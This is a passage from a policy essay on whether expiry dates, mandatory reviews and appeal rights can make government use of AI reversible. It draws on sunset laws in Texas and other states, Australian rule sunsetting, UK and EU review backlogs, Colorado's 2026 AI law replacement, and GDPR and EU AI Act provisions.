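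The law that moved the lottery also limited how many tickets one person can buy and made it a crime to resell printed tickets online. Several senior officials had already resigned. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 3070* ends the lottery itself on 1 September 2029 unless legislators continue it, so they will have to decide whether to keep the games as well as who runs them.

If the benefits agency ended in the same way, its eligibility system would probably move to the new department along with the staff and the supplier's contract. Claimants with irregular earnings would then get the same refusals from the new department. An expiry date meant to make an AI system reversible therefore has to apply to the authority to use that system, because an agency can end while its systems keep running.

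### Agencies that nobody wanted to close

In 2017 Texas nearly lost agencies that had no serious opponents. Late in the regular session, the Freedom Caucus, a group of conservative House members, blocked a bill that would have extended several expiring agencies. The Senate could still have acted, but Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who presides over it, held back the legislation. According to The Texas Tribune's *Here’s everything you need to know about the must-pass “sunset" bills* (2017), he wanted the House to pass limits on local property taxes and a "bathroom bill" regulating which toilets transgender people could use.

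Five agencies were at risk, including the Texas Medical Board. Together they regulated more than 200,000 jobs, and without the board the state could not have licensed new doctors (Community Impact, 2017). The governor had to call a special session, and in August the House passed the renewal bills unanimously (Associated Press, 2017).

Gersen anticipated this hold-up problem in his work on temporary legislation. Threatening to let a benefits agency expire would work equally well for extracting concessions if the agency had no caseworkers left.

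Baugus and Bose began their study of state sunset laws expecting that legislators mainly used the reviews to extract favours from interest groups. They found little sign of this. Of 25 states with readily available information, five had review committees that were more partisan than the legislature as a whole, and four gave legislative leaders a role in the process. Only one state had both features. But these measures are indirect and would not detect a hold-up like Patrick's, which depended on his control of the Senate's business rather than on who sat on a review committee.

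### States that adopted sunset laws and gave them up

Colorado passed the first general state sunset law in 1976. Daniels's *Termination, Innovation and the American States* reports that 36 states had one by 1981. Common Cause, a citizens' group that promoted a model sunset law, counted 271 boards and agencies that states had ended in the first six years. The researcher Richard Kearney put the total at about 325 by January 1989. If the two counts are comparable, states ended only about 54 more bodies in roughly the next six years, possibly because the early reviews had removed the easiest targets.

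Kearney also found that twelve states had repealed or suspended their laws. Some had first abolished many public bodies, including 50 in Illinois and 28 in Arkansas. He suggested that some legislatures had found other ways to oversee agencies, while others could not keep up with the work. Part-time legislators with few professional staff struggle to evaluate dozens of agencies. An earlier study by Keith Hamm and Roby Robertson had found that legislatures with little professional capacity were among the most likely to adopt sunset laws, so the states that most wanted help with oversight were often poorly equipped to do the reviews.

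Some states that abandoned their sunset laws later returned to sunset review. Arkansas, Delaware, Illinois, Nebraska and Nevada were all among Kearney's twelve, but Baugus and Bose list each as having some form of sunset review in 2010. Florida, by contrast, eliminated its process in 2011. A government that relies on expiry dates to control AI will face the same capacity problem, probably in a harder form. Judging whether an eligibility model wrongly refuses seasonal workers takes more technical skill than judging whether a state needs a separate board for a small profession.

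### Did sunset laws make states richer?

The most ambitious attempt to measure the benefits of sunset laws is Quandt and Jones's *An Iridescent Sunset* (*Journal of Regulatory Economics*, 2025), which uses yearly data on American states from 1963 to 2022. In a summary for the Archbridge Institute, Quandt puts the average gain at about 27% of real GDP per person, or roughly $9,000, within ten years of a state adopting sunset provisions.

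The estimate comes from a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose income per person rises from $30,000 to $36,000 in a state that adopts a sunset law, and from $28,000 to $32,000 in states that do not. The adopting state gained $6,000 and the others gained $4,000, so the method attributes the extra $2,000 to the law. This is correct only if the adopting state would also have gained $4,000 without the law. Quandt and Jones make the weaker assumption that the states would have followed parallel paths after adjustment for some of the differences between them.

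A gain of 27% is very hard to believe. Over ten years, it would require about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth a year, in a country where real income per person has typically grown by around 2% a year. The laws would have had to more than double growth for a decade, though they mostly led to the closure of minor boards.

The Texas figures also leave nearly all of the $9,000 unexplained. The state has about 30 million people, so $1.1 billion in savings comes to less than $40 each over four decades. Lighter regulation could also bring benefits that don't appear in the state budget. The commission says that reviews before two recent sessions eliminated 68 types of licence, registration and permit, which more than 100,000 businesses and individuals had held. If 100,000 holders each gained $10,000 a year, which seems a high estimate for occupations such as cemetery broker and guard-dog trainer,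 the total would be about $33 a year for each Texan.

Differences between the states are a more likely explanation. The adopters on Daniels's list include Alaska, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Texas and Wyoming, all big producers of oil and gas. They adopted their laws between 1976 and 1979, shortly before or during a steep rise in oil prices. Non-adopters include Michigan, Ohio and Wisconsin, where manufacturing suffered badly in the early 1980s. Statistical adjustment may not completely remove such differences. Quandt reports that the average effect becomes meaningfully smaller when he and Jones exclude states without a good match, and that some groups of adopters show negative effects. The estimates also vary considerably. The study's data description gives a gain of $14,000, or 59.8%, while the Cicero Institute's *New Research* gives a range of 27 to 60%.

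Quandt and Jones also used synthetic control, which compares each state with a weighted mix of other states whose combined income had closely followed its own before the law. The estimated effect is any gap that opens afterwards. The only robust result was for Tennessee, which gained about $3,000 per person after a change in 1991. New rules there expire within a year unless the legislature renews them, which is much stricter than a review every 12 years. Results for New Hampshire and Utah were inconclusive. The Tennessee figure is more plausible than the national one, but it comes from a single state, and something else that happened there in the 1990s could explain it.

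Quandt is chief economist at the Cicero Institute, a policy organisation that argues for changes to state rulemaking in *Sunset and Cost Benefit Analysis Reforms in the State Regulatory Process* (2024), so his employer has an interest in the answer. But sceptics can rerun the analysis because he and Jones have posted their data and code. Their interpretation is also more modest than their headline number. They think sunset laws produce a one-time gain from clearing out low-value agencies and rules, which would fit the slowdown in terminations during the 1980s.

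Even when estimated correctly, GDP is a poor measure of reversibility. Benefit payments are transfers, which GDP does not count, so wrongly refusing a seasonal worker's claim does not directly reduce it. GDP might even rise if a state let an expensive safeguard expire. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review* measures the level of regulation, which is closer to what sunset laws are supposed to affect. It compares all fifty states and finds that sunset provisions are the most effective of the review procedures at lowering that level. But less regulation is an improvement only if states removed the right rules, because safeguards such as the requirement that a person check every refusal are also regulation.

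### Australia's ten-year limit on rules

Australia applies expiry dates to rules instead of agencies. Under a 2003 law, most federal "legislative instruments", the detailed rules that ministers and agencies make using powers from parliament, expire about ten years after registration. Under the timetable in the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Sunsetting of legislative instruments* (2025), a rule registered on 2 April 2015 would expire on 1 October 2025. About 18 months before each expiry date, the Attorney-General gives parliament a list of the rules due to expire.

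An agency that still needs a rule is supposed to review it, consult on a new version and register the replacement in time. It also has several ways to get an extension:

- The Attorney-General can defer the expiry date by up to two years.
- If the government plans to review a group of related rules together, the Attorney-General can align their expiry dates, postponing some by up to five years.
- Either house of parliament can vote to keep a rule for another ten years without anyone rewriting it.

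The Attorney-General can grant both a deferral and an alignment for the same rule, which could then last about 17 years before first expiring. A deferral cannot revive a rule that has already lapsed, and the Office of Parliamentary Counsel warns that agencies often underestimate how long it takes to replace one. A rule that protects claimants could therefore disappear because an overworked department started work on its replacement too late, even if nobody had decided to end it.

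Some rules are exempt from expiry, and Stephen Argument's *Is ‘Sunsetting’ Limping Off into the Sunset?* describes how these exemptions grew. The original Act exempted about 50 types of instrument. Regulations under it at first exempted another six classes, and eventually 58. In 2016 the government also exempted all of the 1994 Migration Regulations, which determine who can get a visa and on what conditions. They would otherwise have expired in October 2018. The government replaced the expiry date with a duty to review them every ten years, but with no requirement to publish the result or change anything.

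The immigration minister argued that remaking the regulations would be expensive and would create uncertainty for millions of visa holders and applicants. He added that the government already amended them several times a year. Argument, a former legal adviser to the Senate committee that examined the exemption, replied that if frequent amendments had kept the regulations up to date, remaking them should not be very difficult. He also pointed out that many other departments with complicated rules could make the same case. The committee was unhappy with the government's explanations but eventually let the exemption stand.

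People do plan their lives around visa rules, and a botched replacement could hurt them badly. But the minister's argument gets stronger as a set of rules grows and more people depend on it, which is also when a mistake in it does the most harm. A benefits agency could make the same argument about its eligibility system after ten years of connecting it to other offices. If an expiry regime grants exemptions on these grounds, it will tend to exempt the systems that are hardest to reverse.

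The Australian scheme as a whole has not necessarily failed. A later official review found the Act still fit for purpose and made 28 recommendations, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *2021-22 Review of the Legislation Act 2003* (2021).

The US Department of Health and Human Services tried a more abrupt approach in January 2021, when it issued a rule under which many of its existing regulations would have expired unless the department reviewed them by a deadline. The department withdrew the rule in 2022, before it took effect. The Mercatus Center's *A Sensible Sunset Review Process for Kansas* notes that the department had exempted certain classes of regulation, some of which it already reviewed every year. Whether the rest survived would have depended partly on whether the department had enough staff to finish its reviews, so useful rules could have expired without anyone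 examining them. Sunset review can also renew bad rules without anyone examining them. The lawyer Jason Schwartz, quoted by the Idaho Freedom Foundation, wrote that Idaho extended its rules "more or less automatically" under sunset review.

### Powers that governments want to keep

Governments have often attached expiry dates to counter-terrorism powers, which legislatures tend to pass quickly, with poor information and amid controversy. Legislatures could easily pass emergency AI laws under the same conditions. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Post Legislative Scrutiny* (2023) reports that governments rarely let counter-terrorism powers lapse on schedule. One set of special powers for Australia's domestic intelligence agency was due to expire in 2006, but by 2023 several extensions had moved the date to September 2025.

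Section 215 of the US Patriot Act, which let investigators obtain business records in national security cases, expired in March 2020 after the House and Senate failed to agree on a renewal. An older, narrower power came back into force, and investigators could keep using the expired version in investigations that had begun before the deadline.

These consequences of expiry were easier to tolerate than those Texas legislators faced in 2017, when a lapse would have left the state unable to license new doctors.

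Expiry dates can also be useful when lawmakers renew a power. Several American legislators have said that sunset clauses were important in getting information from the executive about how it was using counter-terrorism powers.

The Law Reform Commission also lists some disadvantages. A legislator with doubts about a power may vote for it because it is supposedly temporary, and so postpone an argument she should have had at the start. Temporary laws can also make similar or harsher measures more likely later by changing what people regard as normal. Fagan (2013) similarly argues in *After the sunset* that a temporary law can keep affecting behaviour after it expires.

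### What a count of terminations can show

Baugus and Bose collected the results of 505 reviews in 11 states, mostly from between 2005 and 2014. Those states ended 104 of the boards and laws under review, or 21%. But Ohio accounted for 274 of the reviews and 79 of the terminations, because it reviews an unusually large number of small boards and temporary committees. Without Ohio, the share falls to about 11%, and four of the other ten states ended none. A state can therefore have a high termination rate because it reviews many minor bodies.

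Abolishing an agency also does not always end its work. Maryland abolished its State Board of Electrologists, which regulated permanent hair removal, because the profession had become too small to support a separate board. It then created an electrology committee under the state's nursing board. Florida had ended 90 agencies under its sunset law by about 1990, but had also created 104 new ones. These may have been sensible reorganisations, but they do not show that the states had stopped doing what the old bodies did.

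A count of terminations also leaves out changes short of abolition, as the bargaining model showed. Baugus and Bose looked at 15 reviews from various states, a sample they call unscientific. Legislatures renewed five of the bodies or laws without significant changes and seven with significant changes or recommendations. They abolished two and postponed a decision on one.

Baugus and Bose think the changes happen because sunset dates give legislators a threat they otherwise lack. Most state legislatures are part-time, and an agency usually sits inside a much larger department. Threatening the whole department's budget over one agency is rarely credible, but a sunset date lets legislators threaten that agency's existence alone. A Texas senator, Carl Parker, said that with sunset "even the lowliest legislator can have an impact". An occasional termination keeps the threat believable. Texas once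 let the board that regulated its dentists expire after it failed to reach a compromise that legislators wanted.

In Australia, counting lapses would also miss some rules that disappear because of the deadline, since they appear in the records as ordinary repeals. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel advises agencies to repeal a rule promptly if their review finds that they no longer need it. When an agency replaces an expiring rule, the office's practice is to repeal the old one explicitly instead of letting it lapse. A very low number of lapses could therefore mean that agencies renew everything without thinking, or that they clear out useless rules before the deadline.

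The legal scholar John Finn, whose work the Law Reform Commission discusses, argues that sunset clauses should be judged by whether they deliver the information and deliberation their supporters promise, not by how often legislatures end agencies or rules. This test is better but harder to apply, because legislators may hold hearings and demand reports without changing their minds.

The most useful cases for studying reversibility are those with good evidence of a serious fault before the deadline. Suppose a state reviews 100 agencies, ten of which have a fault that only abolition would fix, and it abolishes ten. The termination rate is 10% whether the state abolished the ten faulty agencies or ten harmless boards that lacked influential supporters. The use rate in the worked example would be 100% in the first case and zero in the second. Telling these outcomes apart requires a record of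 what legislators knew about each agency when they voted, and of what they changed in the agencies they kept.

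## Whether promised reviews take place, and what AI laws promise

When British ministers regulate business through secondary legislation (detailed rules made under powers from Parliament), sections 28 to 31 of the Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015 normally require them to check later whether the rules work. The department responsible must publish a "post-implementation review" within five years of the rules taking effect, and at least every five years after that. Because this is a review clause, the rules stay in force when a department misses the deadline, which happens more often than not.

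### The British backlog

The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), an independent body that checks the evidence behind British regulations, has complained about late reviews for years. The RPC's *Defra improves performance on Post Implementation Reviews, but other departments lag behind* (2025) lists what an evaluation should ask:

- Did the regulation achieve its original objectives?
- Did it have unintended consequences?
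- Is there still a case for intervening, and does outside evidence support it?
- Might an alternative to regulation now be more appropriate?
- If the regulation is still necessary, what should change?

The second question would be relevant to the caseworker at the invented benefits agency, since wrongful refusals are an unintended consequence of trying to reduce payment errors. But the British duty covers rules that affect business, so it would not require anyone to review an eligibility system that a ministry had simply bought.

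In 2021, departments were completing only 40% of reviews on time (RPC, 2025). By February 2025, the share was under 40%. Since the start of 2021, departments had sent the RPC 30 reviews of existing rules to scrutinise, compared with 140 assessments of proposed measures.

In April 2025 the RPC published its first league table, which showed 85 overdue reviews, more than 40% of them from the Department for Transport. The RPC also wrote to the top civil servants of the eight departments with four or more overdue reviews, asking them to commit to catching up. By December the total had fallen to 47. The RPC's *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026) reports that it was still 47 in May 2026, partly because new reviews had become overdue.

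| Department | When it promised to finish | Overdue reviews in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | June 2025 | 9 |
| Housing | November 2026 | 6 |
| Business and Trade | July 2025, then April 2026 | 5 |
| Energy | Summer to autumn 2025, then April 2026 | 5 |
| Science | April 2026 | 4 |
| Treasury | "In due course" | 3 |
| Environment (Defra) | "At the earliest opportunity" | 1 |

Some departments that missed their promise still made substantial progress. Transport went from at least 35 overdue reviews to nine. Four of the five at Business and Trade had only recently become overdue, so that department had nearly cleared its old backlog. But Energy completed only one review between December and May. The Ministry of Justice and the Health and Safety Executive had no overdue reviews left. The government's list, *Post-implementation reviews outstanding across government 2015 to 2026* (2026),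 also has six entries for the Food Standards Agency, as many as for the housing ministry, but the RPC did not discuss the agency's entries in its update.

The backlog and the on-time rate measure different things. A department that finished every review a month late would have an on-time rate of zero and hardly any backlog. The backlog can also fall without a review. The science department's list, for example, lost one entry because new legislation had come into force.

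Defra, the environment department, improved the most. In March 2023 the Office for Environmental Protection, a watchdog for England and Northern Ireland, criticised the government for failing to publish reviews of environmental law. *Regulating to achieve environmental outcomes*, a National Audit Office report, puts Defra's backlog that month at 63. The RPC gives a figure of 56, which it attributes to the environmental watchdog, but this may include reviews that were not yet overdue.

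The environment secretary then promised Parliament that Defra would clear the backlog by the end of 2024. Under the plan in Defra's *OEP PIR report government response*, each overdue review would get its own deadline, a new digital tool would track progress, and the department's executive committee would receive regular reports. Defra also brought in outside lawyers to check that it had found every review it owed, which suggests that it had not been certain. It published 64 reviews between the start of 2023 and February 2025. It missed the promised date, but by May 2026 its one remaining review was awaiting publication.

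This is encouraging for supporters of review clauses, because a large backlog turned out to be mostly a management problem. It is weaker evidence that the reviews were good. The RPC scrutinised only ten of the 64, because it checks a review only if the original rule's expected effect on business was above a threshold. That threshold was £5 million a year at the time and is now £10 million. Defra reviewed its own rules in the other 54 without RPC scrutiny.

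### Completed reviews that change nothing

A department can also complete a review, learn that a rule works badly and leave it unchanged. The RPC's *From review to reform* (2026) describes "many cases" in which a review gave well-supported reasons for amending a regulation and nobody followed them up. The RPC gives no count, so there is no British figure for how many completed reviews lead to repeal or amendment. It observes that such changes can wait indefinitely because they are less urgent than new policies. It wants every review that recommends a change to come with an action plan, a timetable, a named official or team, and a way to track progress.

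Failing to carry out reviews and ignoring completed ones need different remedies. A league table exposes a department that has not done its reviews, but a department can top the table by publishing reviews and then ignoring them.

The worked example shows how much both failures could matter. Suppose the benefits agency relies on a single review, at the end of year 5, to get out of a flawed system. If the review always takes place on time and the agency then always leaves a flawed system, adoption is worth 20. If the review comes a year late, adoption is worth 7.4, and if two years late, −5.2.

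Now suppose that, when there is a flaw, the review takes place on time and leads to exit with probability p, and otherwise the agency never leaves. Adoption is then worth −40 + 60p, so the agency should adopt only if p is above two thirds. With p at 0.4, roughly the British on-time rate, adoption is worth −16. That estimate is too pessimistic about late reviews, which it treats as worthless. It also assumes that every on-time review finds the flaw and leads to action, which is too optimistic.

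### Late reviews in the European Union

EU laws often require the European Commission to report on how they are working. The European Court of Auditors' *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (2018) examined the reviews that four Commission departments carried out or had under way between 2013 and 2016. Of 85 reviews with a legal deadline, 69 were late, by an average of just over a year. Full evaluations were on average just over 16 months late, a delay that would reduce the value of adoption in the worked example from 20 to about 3. The Commission rarely told the Parliament and the Council, which jointly pass EU laws, why a review was late.

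Some of the delay came from member states that were slow to put laws into effect or report on them. Poorly chosen deadlines also contributed. One law required an evaluation after three years, while another allowed ten years for a report on implementation, which is a simpler task. Under Commission guidance, an evaluation normally needs at least three full years of data, so a review done on time can come too early to reveal much.

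Reviewers often lacked information as well. Of 102 laws the auditors checked, 29 had no clause requiring member states to monitor the law's effects. Of the 80 completed reviews that included an evaluation, two thirds had acknowledged limitations in their data. A benefits agency would have the same problem if it started collecting evidence about wrongful refusals only when its review was due.

The auditors found that 79 of 88 completed reviews clearly stated an outcome or next steps, but none of the four departments routinely reported whether it had taken those steps. Within six months of publication, the Parliament had reacted to 17 of 77 reports and the Council to 27.

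In one example the auditors give, a Commission review acknowledged in November 2013 that the official emissions test for cars might not represent real driving, so cars on the road could emit more than the legal limits. Two months later, the Commission published an impact assessment for a proposal to reduce vehicle emissions without taking this finding into account. In September 2015 the "Dieselgate" scandal broke. Volkswagen had used software to recognise the test and reduce emissions while it was running. The review had not uncovered this, but moving quickly to measure emissions on the road would have made such cheating harder.

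Even so, the auditors judged the EU's system better than those of most member states, and the OECD ranked it fifth among its members in 2015, with the United Kingdom second. The OECD's index covered methods, transparency, quality control and how systematically governments used reviews. A high ranking evidently does not guarantee punctual reviews, since six years later British departments were completing only 40% of theirs on time.

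### What American agencies did with their reviews

Since 1980, Section 610 of the US Regulatory Flexibility Act has required federal agencies to review, within ten years, rules that have a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small businesses and other small organisations. Agencies decide which of their rules qualify, and GAO's *Regulatory Flexibility Act* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors, found that they interpreted the requirements differently. The Transportation Department planned to check all its rules between 1998 and 2008 to see which qualified. Some agencies used the public notices meant to announce upcoming reviews to report the results of finished ones, when it was too late for anyone to contribute.

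American Action Forum's *The Failed Promise of Section 610 Reviews* notes that the Act does not penalise agencies that fail to comply. Amendments in 1996 let people challenge an agency's final decisions on these reviews in court, but the Forum, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, found no such challenge. Congressional Research Service's *Reexamining Rules* concludes that a duty to review rules probably needs clear criteria, tracking, political oversight and meaningful enforcement. Britain's league table is a way of tracking reviews, and a sunset clause is a drastic form of enforcement.

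American figures on how often reviews lead to changes seem to conflict. GAO's *Reexamining Regulations* (2007) counted more than 1,300 reviews that a group of agencies completed between 2001 and 2006. It found that the mandatory ones most often led to no change. GAO's 2014 report with the same main title found that almost all completed reviews led agencies to change a rule or take some other action. In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, the lawyer Kevin Frazier writes that 22 agencies revised, clarified or eliminated regulatory text in 90% of completed reviews.

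Frazier attributes the difference partly to administrations taking reviews more or less seriously. He also infers that legislators probably get many statutes wrong, since even rules made after long consultation needed reform so often. But the rate of reform also depends on how agencies chose the rules to review. The later reviews came largely from a presidential initiative that gave agencies considerable freedom to choose, and an agency will naturally pick rules it already wants to change. If 50 of an agency's 1,000 rules need changing, its rate of change will be 100% if it reviews only those 50 but 5% if a statute makes it review all 1,000, even though it fixes the same rules in both cases.

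A low rate of change among mandatory reviews may mean that agencies reviewed rules superficially or that most rules were sound, so it does not show that the reviews are useless. Mandatory reviews have an important advantage over voluntary ones for flawed AI systems, because an agency pleased with a system's falling error rate would not choose to review it.

A review's purpose also affects its findings. Frazier gives three examples of successful reviews, taken from the economist Joseph Aldy. Chemical labelling rules changed to save manufacturers about $2.5 billion over five years, simpler reporting was expected to save hospitals $5 billion, and ending an overlapping requirement would save the dairy industry about $650 million. The RPC likewise promotes reviews as a way to help the British government cut the administrative costs of regulation by 25%. These aims are reasonable, but companies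 can document what a rule costs them, whereas a wrongly refused claimant may not know about the mistake. Reviewers who mainly look for savings could conclude that the agency's AI system should handle more claims.

### Review duties for AI laws and AI systems

The EU AI Act relies on review clauses. As adopted in 2024, Article 112 requires the Commission to consider once a year whether to change the Act's lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses. By 2 August 2028, the Commission must report on whether to add new areas to the high-risk list and whether to strengthen transparency and supervision. By 2 August 2029, it must report on its evaluation of the whole Act. It must then repeat both reports every four years. The Commission must propose amendments if necessary, but no part of the Act lapses if the Commission misses a deadline.

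The evaluation may come too early. The duties for AI that assesses benefit eligibility start only in December 2027, so the Commission will have at most 20 months of experience with them if the 2029 date stands. Its own guidance recommends three full years. If the Commission is late by the average that the auditors found, it will report in late 2030, with nearly three years of data.

Article 112 also requires the Commission to review the AI Act itself, not the systems it covers. The Commission could publish a thorough evaluation on time without anyone checking whether a particular benefits agency's system wrongly refuses seasonal workers.

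In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, written for the Council of Europe, the Dutch legal scholar Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius proposes a three-year evaluation of individual systems. It would check whether the system has "brought what was hoped for". Three years is a good interval for the agency in the worked example. If the agency always stops using a flawed system at the end of year 3, adoption is worth 45.2, more than twice as much as with a review at the end of year 5.

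Zuiderveen Borgesius also recommends that organisations consider publishing yearly reports and monitor their systems during use, because the people and circumstances a system models change over time. These steps would help with the missing data that the EU auditors described. But organisations need to define "what was hoped for" carefully. The invented agency's system would pass an evaluation that measured only whether payment errors fell, so the agency should write down before it starts that it also wants to pay everyone who qualifies. His proposal does not specify who should carry out the evaluation or who has to act on it, which is where the RPC thinks British reviews often fail.

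Cities could put similar duties into contracts. *The urban right to AI*, a doctoral thesis by Rashid Mushkani at the Université de Montréal, proposes that cities commission, evaluate and periodically recommission AI systems, as they should streets. Under a recommissioning clause, a city would have to make a new decision to keep a system. The thesis also sets out events that would trigger recommissioning, which could help if a supplier replaced the underlying model a month after a scheduled review. These clauses remain a proposal. Mushkani's studies in Montréal tested how residents judge streets and images of public spaces, and whether a model could learn from their judgements, not whether a city would enforce such a clause.

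A legislature could also combine a review duty with an expiry date, so that an agency's authority to use an AI system ends if the agency has not published its evaluation by the deadline. The agency would then risk losing a system it wants to keep, whereas a British department loses nothing by missing a review. The threat is credible only if the agency can process claims without the system. An expiry date also wouldn't prevent an agency from publishing a superficial evaluation on time, so someone outside the agency would need the power to reject evaluations.

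### Sunset and sunrise clauses in AI statutes

Most American proposals for expiry dates in AI law concern rules that restrain AI. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue that legislators are far more likely to regulate AI too hastily than too late, and that bad statutes tend to stay in force because businesses adapt to them and some come to depend on them. They point to bills in California and New York that applied duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The drafters meant to cover only the largest models, but as computing power grows, such a threshold will cover many ordinary ones.

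They propose three remedies for legislators who insist on passing AI statutes. The first is a sunset clause, which would make supporters of an audit requirement show that it reduces risk before they could renew it. The second is a mandatory review that specifies who conducts it, what they measure and which findings lead to revision or repeal. The third is a "sunrise clause", which delays a law until certain conditions are met, such as the regulator having enough expertise to understand the documents companies must give it.

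Frazier illustrates the problem that sunrise clauses address with California's privacy agency, which fell behind on deadlines for writing its rules, leading a court to postpone their enforcement. He suggests that legislators could have delayed the obligations until the agency had hired a certain number of technical and operational staff. This would spare companies from complying with rules that nobody is ready to apply, but it would also give the law's opponents an easy way to block it. If a privacy law takes effect only when its regulator has 50 technical staff, a budget committee can prevent it from taking effect by funding only 40 positions.

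A legislature could use the same idea to protect claimants by barring the benefits agency from switching on its AI system until caseworkers had tested the manual fallback and an independent team was collecting evidence on refusals. A shortage of money or staff would then delay the automation, and caseworkers would keep deciding claims as before.

Dickinson and Frazier doubt that American legislators will adopt any of these devices, because voters reward visible action more than patient evaluation. They prefer to rely mainly on judges, who can apply existing law on defamation, defective products and negligence to AI case by case. Frazier also describes how sunset clauses can fail. Legislators can win over opponents by promising a faithful review, but the temporary law can become permanent if the political mood shifts or the evaluation omits critical information. If the criteria for renewal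 are vague, companies don't know how much to invest in compliance. He suggests that university centres for AI law evaluate statutes independently. These centres could also evaluate public AI systems if agencies gave them the records.

### Colorado reverses its AI Act

In 2026 Colorado's legislature undid an AI law without waiting for a review or an expiry date. The governor had signed the original act, one of the first broad state laws on AI, in May 2024. It was due to take effect in February 2026, but the state moved the date to 30 June (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). On 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement while a lawsuit continued (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

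The replacement bill became law within two weeks of its introduction, according to the legislative record in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Senators introduced it on 1 May. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 on 7 May and the House 57 to 6 on 9 May, and the governor signed it on 14 May, so the original act never took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law's duties start on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warns that a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay them.

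Colorado's new law still covers AI that materially influences important decisions about people, including those on public benefits. Organisations must tell people when they use such a system, explain its role in plain language within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, and keep records for at least three years. People can ask for a human to review the decision. Legislators dropped the annual impact assessments and the duty to take reasonable care, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

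Those assessments were the closest thing in the original act to a regular review of each AI system. Without them, an organisation must respond to a person who objects but doesn't have to check all its decisions for patterns every year. The three-year minimum for keeping records could also be too short. If an agency deletes records as soon as the law allows, a review at the end of year 5 will have no records from the first two years to compare with the refusals that began in year 3.

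The reversal was harder than the 13 days from introduction to signature suggest. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes several years of negotiation between groups that wanted more regulation and those worried about its costs, and many technology companies had warned that the original act would drive business out of the state. The pending lawsuit gave legislators another reason to act. Nearly all of them voted for the new law, so it was not simply a victory of industry over the public. The case shows that an ordinary bill can reverse an AI law quickly once the main organised groups accept a compromise.

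The timing made the original act easier to repeal. No agency had built its routines around it, no regulator had enforced it, and no claimant had yet won anything under it, so few people had much to lose. Many people would have much to lose from the removal of an AI system that has processed claims for five years, which is why a later government in Peterson's model undoes only part of what it inherits. If this difference is common, legislatures will find it easier to repeal safeguards that have not taken effect than to remove AI systems already in use, at least through ordinary legislation.

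Early repeal also meant that Colorado learned little from the original act. Nobody will find out whether annual assessments would have caught systems that treat people unfairly, or whether they would have cost as much as companies feared. If the legislature had let the assessments run for three years and then reviewed them, it would have had evidence on both questions, though companies would have had to pay for the assessments in the meantime.

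The companies gained most clearly from the repeal, since they avoid the cost of the assessments and the wider duty of care. EPIC, an American privacy group, complains in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the new law exempts many industries likely to use AI for important decisions, and that people cannot sue when a company violates their rights under it. The people an assessment would have helped are harder to organise, because most of them can't know in advance that an AI system will refuse them a job, a loan or a benefit. Easy reversal favours whoever is paying attention when the legislature meets. This is sometimes a claimants' organisation, but companies can usually afford to follow every session.

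The new law also puts an expiry date on a protection for companies. Until 1 January 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days' notice and a chance to correct a violation, if correction is possible, before taking it to court. Companies that want to keep this protection after that date will have to persuade the legislature to pass another bill.

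## How often people contest automated decisions, and what happens when they do

A person who objects to a decision can appeal without waiting for a legislature or a department to review the whole system. Judging by the available figures, most people who could appeal don't, but those who do often win. There is much less evidence that successful appeals change the system for anyone else.

### From a refusal to a correction

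Suppose the invented benefits agency's system refuses a seasonal worker because it cannot verify her income. For an appeal to help her, and then to help other people like her, six things have to happen:

1. She learns of the decision. A refusal letter is enough, but if the system only moves her down a waiting list, she may never find out.
2. She learns that AI was involved. She can appeal without knowing this, but she will probably argue about her own payslips and not about how the system treats irregular earnings.
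3. She gets reasons specific enough to answer.
4. She files the appeal before the deadline.
5. The appeal reaches someone with the power to change the result, who looks at it properly.
6. The agency corrects the system as well as her claim.

The first five steps get her the money. Other seasonal workers benefit only from the sixth.

### The rights on paper

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human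 intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A benefits agency would probably rely on a law instead. That law must contain "suitable measures" to protect people, but Article 22 does not list them.

The agency could argue that its decisions are not "solely" automated, because a manager signs every batch of refusals. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* warns that people may rubber-stamp what a computer has prepared because they lack the time, context or skills to do anything else, or because following the computer reduces their responsibility. The EU's Court of Justice limited this kind of argument in 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. It held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

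Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that people make with AI's help. It applies to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing eligibility for public benefits, except critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the article does not entitle her to a new decision.

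It is unclear when people can start using this right. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date, but an amending law postponed the obligations for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it already applies. But the postponed sections include the rule that classifies systems as high-risk and the duty to tell people that an organisation is using such a system on them. Before December 2027, an agency may therefore dispute a claimant's right to an explanation, and many claimants won't know that such a system was used on them.

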